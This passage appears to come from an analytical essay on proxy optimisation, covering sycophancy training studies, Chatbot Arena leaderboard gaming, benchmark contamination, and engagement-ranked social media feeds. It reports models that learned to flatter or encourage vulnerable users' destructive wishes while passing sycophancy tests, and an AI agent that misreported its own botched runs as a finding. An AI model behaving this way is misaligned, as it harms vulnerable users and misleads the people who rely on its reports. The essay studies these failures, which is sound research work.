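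Williams and colleagues trained a model in simulated therapy sessions where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encourage their destructive wishes, while treating the others properly. When the researchers gave it a private scratchpad, it sometimes reasoned strategically about users, but mostly it justified whatever training had rewarded. This is better evidence of a tendency to seek approval than anything made public about GPT-4o. But the researchers had written hints of gullibility into the vulnerable users' backgrounds, and a model could learn to respond to those hints without any general aim of being liked.

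In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated users' emotional reactions without telling it what the users wanted. They varied the share of users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. For every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, the share of at-fault posters whom the model told they were in the right rose by about three to four percentage points. Without such users in training, the model's behaviour barely changed. Training with them made the model readier to side with all posters, though it still distinguished guilty posters from innocent ones as well as before.

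Endorsement of at-fault posters rose almost as much when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as when they didn't (13 points). If the model had been tailoring its answers to win each person's approval, it should have been more candid with people who asked for candour, so the result is better explained by general leniency. But when the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it supported those who wanted validation almost regardless of fault and was tougher on the rest. Whether training produces general leniency or targeted flattery may therefore depend partly on what the model can learn about its users, which makes memory and personalization more important.

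A developer could test for sycophancy, as OpenAI promised to do, and still approve a similar update. The manipulative models in Williams and colleagues' experiment often did no worse on standard sycophancy tests than they had before training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the main model's score on one such test changed by at most about four points, although endorsement of posters who were at fault had risen by 6 to 25 points.

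Neither team looked inside the network to see whether it has an explicit goal and searches for ways to reach it, as Hubinger and colleagues would require of an optimizer. It would be revealing to test whether a model finds ways to win approval that training never rewarded, or stops agreeing with a user who is known to prefer criticism. OpenAI's postmortem reports no such test on HH. GPT-4o may have acquired a tendency to seek approval, but the incident can be explained without one, and OpenAI would have had the same reasons to launch HH either way.

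## Leaderboards, benchmarks and the research field that selects on them

OpenAI chose its April 2025 update from a handful of candidates, while AI researchers collectively choose from thousands. Research groups vary their models, data and training methods, test them on the same benchmarks and publish the variants that score best. Other groups then copy and modify those variants. No single group controls which variants the field keeps, and because researchers seldom publish their failures, outsiders can't tell how many attempts preceded a record score.

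A benchmark score is a proxy for how well a model does some kind of work, and selecting on it can mislead a field in two ways. A group that tests many variants will probably publish one whose score was inflated by luck. The field may also make changes that genuinely improve performance on the benchmark but do little for the work itself. Testing on new questions of the same kind reveals the first problem but not the second, because a model fitted to the benchmark will do well on those questions too.

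### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, also called LM Arena, is the voting site where early versions of GPT-4o did unexpectedly well. Anyone can enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers from different models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site became the standard way of comparing chatbots after its launch in 2023. Because visitors keep asking new questions, it should in principle be harder for developers to prepare for than a fixed test.

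A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that it beats model j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The site's software finds the strengths that best fit the votes. The published score is the logarithm of a model's strength, rescaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their battles, and one with a 20-point lead should win 53%.

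This method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same models. But it assumes that the recorded votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. That assumption fails if a developer can hide results it dislikes.

### Llama 4 and the 27 private variants

When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. Meta disclosed in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. LMArena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the ranked version to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

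Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that they had identified 27 unreleased Meta models competing under temporary names before the launch, in a sample of battles from January to March 2025. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. Meta also had 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. A company could test all of its variants and publish only its preferred variant's score.

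The paper accuses the site of quietly reserving this privilege for a few companies. LMArena's operators deny this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that they published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own ranking.

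### How much luck can add

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, but we can estimate how much a company gains by luck alone. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each measured score equals the true score plus a normally distributed error. The highest of the 27 scores will then be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the true score.

The standard error of a model's score falls as its number of votes, V, rises. If the model wins about half its battles against opponents whose strengths are well established, the natural logarithm of its odds of winning has a standard error of about 2/√V. One unit of that logarithm equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√V points.

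| Votes for each variant | Standard error (points) | Average overstatement for the best of 27 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, since two identical models with this many votes would differ by about 12 points on average. But the criticism still holds, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

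Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. If so, choosing the better version would be ordinary product development, although a rival with only one entry would still be at a disadvantage.

The two sides disagree most about a simulation. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points in the best score from testing ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. These figures conflict, since testing more variants should not produce a smaller gain. LMArena objects that the 100 points depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores, and have nothing to do with the real site. The objection is sound. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean,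 so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times the error that 1,000 votes would produce. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the formula above gives 14.

LMArena also argues that the bias soon disappears because new visitors keep voting. If the site pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants with 2,000 votes each and picks the one with the highest score, which is about 16 points too high. After 2,000 more votes, that score is still about 8 points too high, and after another 18,000 it is less than 2 points too high. LMArena is therefore right about the long run, but the score is most inflated at launch, when journalists and customers are most likely to look at it.

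LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. In this example, about half the bias would remain when the label came off, unless the site discarded the earlier votes. Singh and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the site would publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for instance, three private variants at a time.

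### Fitting a model to the voters

Luck can't plausibly explain the 30-place gap between Maverick's two versions. Meta had tuned the higher-ranked version to please people, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. New voters would probably have preferred them too, so that version would have kept most of its lead however many more votes the site collected.

LMArena says that any substantial gain in score must come from a substantial improvement in the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is true if the best model is the one the site's voters prefer, but these voters are not typical of AI users. Singh and colleagues note that many are software developers and that the site rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

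A developer can also learn what voters ask. According to Singh and colleagues, OpenAI's models received about 20% of all the data the site's visitors produced, and Google's about 19%. Private variants bring in more data because each one takes part in battles. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. In January 2025, 7.3% of the previous month's prompts appeared again word for word.

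To find out how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The researchers also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

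| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. LMArena objected that no human voted in this experiment, so it does not show how much Arena data would raise a model's real Arena score. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those of human voters. But that correlation comes from models not trained for this experiment, and it might weaken once someone optimizes for the test.

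The MMLU results are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they first appear. Practice with open-ended conversation probably wouldn't teach a model much law or chemistry, so the model could have become more useful to many people without doing better on MMLU. A test with different users or longer tasks would have been more informative. The experiment still shows that a developer can greatly raise one measure while leaving another almost unchanged, just by choosing different training data.

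### Whether repeated use wears out a benchmark

A whole field can select on a benchmark for years without ruining it, as seems to have happened with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect new test images, then retested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and a gain on the old images usually went with a slightly larger gain on the new ones. If the field had overfitted to the old images, newer models should have lost the most, because they had been through more selection on those images. The researchers concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were a little harder.

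*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants submit predictions repeatedly. During a competition, contestants see their score on one part of the test data, but the organizers base the final ranking on a part they keep hidden. The two scores generally agreed, and the study found little evidence that contestants had substantially overfitted to the visible part.

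Luck can raise a score only slightly on a large test, which helps explain these results. ImageNet researchers usually test on 50,000 images, so a model that classifies 75% of them correctly has a standard error of only about 0.19 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score about 0.6 points too high, and the best of a million about 0.9 points. On a test with 500 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of 1.8 points. The best of 27 such models would score about 3.6 points too high, which could easily change the order of the leading models.

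The 2019 studies did not address contamination, which occurs when test material appears in a model's training data. ImageNet researchers trained on a fixed set of images separate from the test images, but developers of language models collect training text from the internet, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Contamination can raise a score a lot even if no one tests many variants.

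SWE-bench Verified, until recently the most widely quoted test of AI programming, was vulnerable in both ways. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model has to write a fix that passes each project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. Its staff had re-examined problems that OpenAI's models often failed and found that more than half had faulty tests or descriptions, so a correct fix could fail. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

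Neither fault mattered much while models failed most of the problems. Once a model can solve nearly every problem that has a fair test, it can raise its score further mainly by guessing what a faulty test requires or remembering the original answer. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the score tracked programming ability well over most of its range and poorly at the top. The faults came from how people had built the benchmark, and competition only made them important.

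Other benchmarks have similar problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It approved one, judged three flawed and could not get enough information about the other four. The reviews assessed general quality, so they don't show how many benchmarks people have over-optimized. The available evidence suggests that a large test can remain reliable after years of use if its answers stay out of the training data, and that small public tests are much less reliable.

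### Equal scores and unequal work

A sound benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, judging them by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. None of the six met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

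Each score is the proportion of the requirements for a human employee that a model's work met. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A model seldom has the chance to make this kind of mistake on a benchmark that checks only final answers.

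Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons why models' benchmark scores exceed their usefulness at work. People often design benchmarks to distinguish new models from older ones rather than to compare them with humans. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models for the test. Only training for the test is over-optimization by developers. But the preference for easily graded tasks can also steer research if developers work hardest on abilities that can already be scored.

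The 17-point gap does not show which reason applies, and the choice of tasks may also have contributed to it. The October round had only 11 tasks, so one or two bad results could change an average considerably. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in that round. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it poor at software engineering.

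A single index can also hide ordinary differences in what models are good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Two models with the same overall score may therefore suit different jobs, even if neither was trained for the test.

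Models have improved at real work as their benchmark scores have risen, so this is not proxy failure in Neth's strict sense. Hong and colleagues had to remove a simple chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A buyer who relies on the index may choose the wrong model for a job, but will probably still get a better one than was available a year earlier.

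### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

Some mathematicians make the stronger claim that pursuing a benchmark could damage what it was supposed to measure. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve such problems, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

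Their argument depends on how people used to solve such problems. A mathematician who settled a famous question usually had to invent a method, which others then discussed, simplified and connected to earlier ideas until it could appear in a textbook. A solution was therefore a reliable sign of new understanding. An AI system can produce the solution without anyone doing this work. This corresponds to the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

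Solutions would become less informative, and the medallists think that understanding could also decline. Companies often rush to announce results without properly explaining them or crediting earlier work. Mathematicians give students problems partly to develop their skills, and the profession passes on ideas through people who have worked on them. If AI solves problems faster than anyone can absorb the solutions, the medallists fear that ideas will stop being passed on in this way. They offer no measurements of such a decline, and they say that AI could also enhance mathematical study, depending on what the people who control it decide.

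Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. But he disputes that understanding is everyone's primary goal. It is for some mathematicians, while others, including Gowers, seek it largely in order to solve problems. If he is right, the profession has no single true goal against which to judge the proxy. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

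Two further replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and some human proofs are thousands of pages long, too much for any one person to absorb. In Nguyen's view, machine-checked AI proofs simply give people more results to build on. This answers the worry about using results without understanding them, but not the one about how students will learn to do research.

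M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but also blames the profession. Universities have long judged researchers by counting their papers and citations. Doğan argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. On this account, mathematics already had an outer loop that selected on a proxy, like Neth's imaginary department that maximized its publication count. The loop did limited damage when proving a theorem took a person months of thought, because somebody usually learned something from the effort. AI removes most of that effort but leaves the rewards unchanged.

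The medallists' account of how ideas spread suggests a way to test their prediction. If mathematicians go on to simplify AI proofs, teach them and use their methods on other problems, then solutions will still lead to understanding, even if it comes later and from other people. If the proofs mostly sit unread and students stop attempting hard problems, the medallists will have been right. A major result can take decades to reach a textbook, so companies could solve many more famous problems before anyone knows whether the prediction was correct.

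## Ranking social media feeds by engagement

Social media feeds offer firmer evidence than mathematics, because researchers have run experiments on them for years. The ranking systems are also much simpler than chatbots. They estimate how likely each user is to react to each post, and there is no reason to think they want the reaction. If the feeds harm people, it is because of which reactions companies count and how they use the estimates.

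### How a feed ranker works

Twitter's users wrote about 400 million posts a day, but each user read only a few hundred, according to the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). The platform's software removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and ranks them. The company earns money from advertising, so it wants to keep people entertained, but that aim is too general to determine which of two posts should come first. Companies therefore rank posts by users' predicted reactions to them.

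Models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability p of each kind of reaction to a post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight w, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Twitter published its weights in 2023. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to them, a like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5. The table applies these weights to two posts with invented probabilities, then repeats the calculation with a reply weighted the same as a like.

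| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply = 13.5 | Score, reply = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| Political insult | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0.295 | 0.035 |

More people would like the photo, but with Twitter's weights the insult scores more than three times as high, because people are ten times as likely to reply to it. The insult ranks first with any reply weight above about 2. The predictions are the same in both columns, so more accurate models would not solve the problem.

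Companies also use A/B tests to find which ranking brings the most people back, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's feed. A feed ranked this way uses predicted reactions as a proxy for return visits, which are themselves a proxy for whether the feed is worth people's time.

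A ranker is an optimizer only in the sense that a linear-program solver is, and it can learn a lot about people without having aims for them. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a simple recommender on what nearly 40,000 users of X (formerly Twitter) had shared. The recommender learned to arrange these users politically from left to right, although nobody had designed it to, presumably because politics helps predict what people share.

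### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that start conversations, and that it would predict which posts people might want to interact with (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends, and that he expected time on the site to fall. Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

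Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" with a points system and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. The five-point emojis included the angry face (Nieman Lab, 2021). According to an internal note reported by CNN Business, a comment generally needed at least five different words to count as significant. The company could multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only by membership in the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

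These weights rewarded quarrels as much as friendly conversations. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had attracted 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were long enough to count and came from strangers, they earned as many points as 144,000 likes at full value. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, which gave him a reason to criticize it, but Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo and reached a similar conclusion.

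The change did much of what Facebook intended. Time on the site fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests that August. Posts from close friends were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer thought their feeds had become worse, and its researchers found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshares.

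Political parties also changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative, and Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are adversarial effects in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, with people outside the company exploiting the proxy. The parties' accounts are plausible, although a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own tone. A 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages is weaker evidence, because it followed the clashes over Catalan independence. Facebook's spokesperson noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

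In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how many comments and reshares they were likely to attract as people passed them on. The change was meant to reduce unhealthy interaction, but Zuckerberg declined to extend it widely if it would reduce engagement. Facebook measured that engagement with a score it had introduced as a sign of healthy interaction.

### What users say they want

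Hostile posts might dominate a feed because people choose to follow hostile accounts. To separate this from the effect of ranking, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each user then answered questions about all the tweets, which were shown in random order.

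Tweets the ranking picked expressed more anger than recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the opposing political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Users valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but valued the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time with the ranked feed. If the true goal is to show people what they say they want, the ranking was a proxy failure in Neth's strict sense for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole.

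Asking users what they want may not be enough to reduce hostility. When the researchers picked each person's ten preferred tweets from the combined set of about 20, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Here users' own wishes, rather than the operator's, conflict with society's interest. Breaking ties between equally preferred tweets in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. A platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, so it might do better.

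The weight given to replies may explain part of the gap between users' behaviour and their stated wishes. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the values, such as tradition or caring, expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American X users. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them, with a correlation of −0.15. Democrats liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies tended slightly towards posts that conflicted with those values, as if they were answering posts they disagreed with.

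Replies were 6.8% of the reactions in this study, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the total weight if all the other reactions had been likes. A user who argues with a post may therefore receive more posts like it. The evidence for this feedback loop is tentative because it comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs causal testing. The misalignment between users' values and the promoted ones was also much stronger for Democrats, and in a replication Republicans' values slightly matched the promoted ones.

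### Trials that changed individual feeds

An audit can show what a ranking promotes but not whether it changes people's attitudes for long. In the last three months of 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting American Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The study had 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more (University of Texas at Austin, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*). The change therefore reduced use by about a fifth.

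The chronological feed did not significantly alter political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization, which is hostility toward supporters of the opposing party. It reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased untrustworthy content on both platforms. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, untrustworthy content increased because the chronological feed lacked Meta's ranking, which demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of removing this safeguard and the engagement ranking. It also took place after Facebook had softened the 2018 formula for civic posts, so it did not test the original formula.

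Another trial gave a similar result. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that researchers cut the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Users saw less content with uncivil language, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The estimates were precise enough to be good evidence against a large effect on individuals during an election campaign.

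Turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed. Among them, those who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

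Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the users switched back to a chronological feed. This could explain why the Meta trials found no effects on attitudes, since their users had already spent years with ranked feeds. But the X trial found no effect on affective polarization or party loyalty in either direction. It also doesn't show that optimizing for engagement caused the conservative shift, because X may have ranked posts for other reasons too.

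*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two later trials that kept the ranked feed but changed which posts came first. The participants were 1,256 X users who saw at least some political content. A browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed attitudes such as partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, it moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more to other people's. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

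Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but the change was gone by the survey after the trial. Use of the site did not change significantly. The hostile posts received no more engagement than milder political posts, but political posts overall received more than other posts. An engagement ranker might therefore increase hostility largely by showing people more political posts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 desktop users over six months around the 2024 American election. One ranking promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Averaged over all five, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by 1.5 points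 on a 100-point scale. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so this reverses roughly two and a half years of growth.

The trial found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers had specified ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests with a 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The polarization result would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size with a different method.

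On average, the new rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.20, but increased use of X by 0.32. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not the one that would keep people there longest. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to do less social harm without losing business. However, some of the extra time on X may have come from the other two sites, since the extension changed all three at once. X might not gain if its competitors made the same change.

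### Effects that reach everyone

These trials can't measure everything that ranking does to a society. Suppose engagement ranking raises a person's hostility by d through their own feed and by s through other people. For example, politicians might write angrier posts because those spread further, and the person's friends might become angrier after reading them. A trial that takes individual people off the ranked feed compares people affected by d + s with people affected by s alone, so it measures only d, however large s is.

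Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, made this criticism of the Meta trials. Iyer had spent more than four years at Facebook working on its effects on society. They also argued that attitudes people consider important rarely change within a few months when only one source of information changes. Answers to survey questions about specific experiences, such as seeing a hateful post, change sooner.

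The criticism limits what the null results can show, but it is not evidence that s is large. The best evidence for a wider effect is still what publishers and parties told Facebook about their own posts, though their readers may not have become more hostile as a result. Nobody can randomly assign whole societies to different feeds for years, but a company could introduce a new ranking in some regions earlier than in others and compare them. Facebook changed its ranking early in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, but both had serious conflicts at the time, so a comparison with calmer countries would be hard to interpret.

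### How an outer loop can reward changing the users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training the system to consider only the next click can fail to prevent such changes to users when an outer loop selects among several such systems.

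Their clearest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it either defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, while one that always defects averages −½. Cooperating is like showing a reader an article that gets fewer clicks today but makes the reader more predictable tomorrow. The researchers gave future rewards no weight in training, so the learner should defect, and it did when there was no outer loop.

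They then added population-based training, a common method for tuning machine learning systems. It trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but in large populations the learners now often cooperated. A learner that happens to cooperate most of the time usually starts each step in the better position, so it tends to score higher and get copied. This selection among learners can outweigh the training within each learner, which pushes toward defection.

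Each learner in this test is a single number that sets its probability of defecting, so it can't contain a plan or represent the future. The outer loop doesn't plan either, since it only copies whatever scored well. Yet the resulting learner gives up reward now for more reward later. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this cooperating learner is an optimized artifact, and inspecting it would reveal no wish to influence the future.

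Removing the outer loop would not guarantee safety. Q-learning, a different learning method, also kept cooperating in three of five runs without an outer loop, although it too gave the future no weight. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly experienced cooperating after cooperating and defecting after defecting, and its estimates of the two moves' value ended up about equal.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in the topic the site put first, and they used the site more if that topic interested them and less if it didn't. With 20 recommenders and population-based training as an outer loop, the predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually ended up consisting of one type of reader. Among recommenders with less than 60% accuracy, however, the outer loop reduced the changes.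 The researchers had built the readers' responses into the simulation, so it shows only that an outer loop can strengthen their effects.

The proposed remedy was to keep moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the changes one learner makes benefit a different learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

A long A/B test could, like the outer loop, favor a ranking because it changes users. If each user keeps the same ranking for months and the company judges rankings by return visits, a ranking that gradually makes people more dependent on the feed could win without anyone intending it. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a short test would mostly miss this effect. Gauthier and colleagues showed that a ranking can change its users,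 but not that X chose its ranking for that reason. A company could check for this effect by giving both groups the same ranking after a long test. If the people who had used the winning version still came back more often, at least part of its success would have come from changing them.

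## Training language models to win simulated customers, voters and followers

Unlike a feed ranker, which chooses among posts that people have already written, a language model can write the post itself. Training it on an audience's reactions may therefore change what people are told as well as what they see first. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models had become less honest. The title refers to achieving competitive success by sacrificing alignment, and the work was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

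### Learning from the better of two drafts

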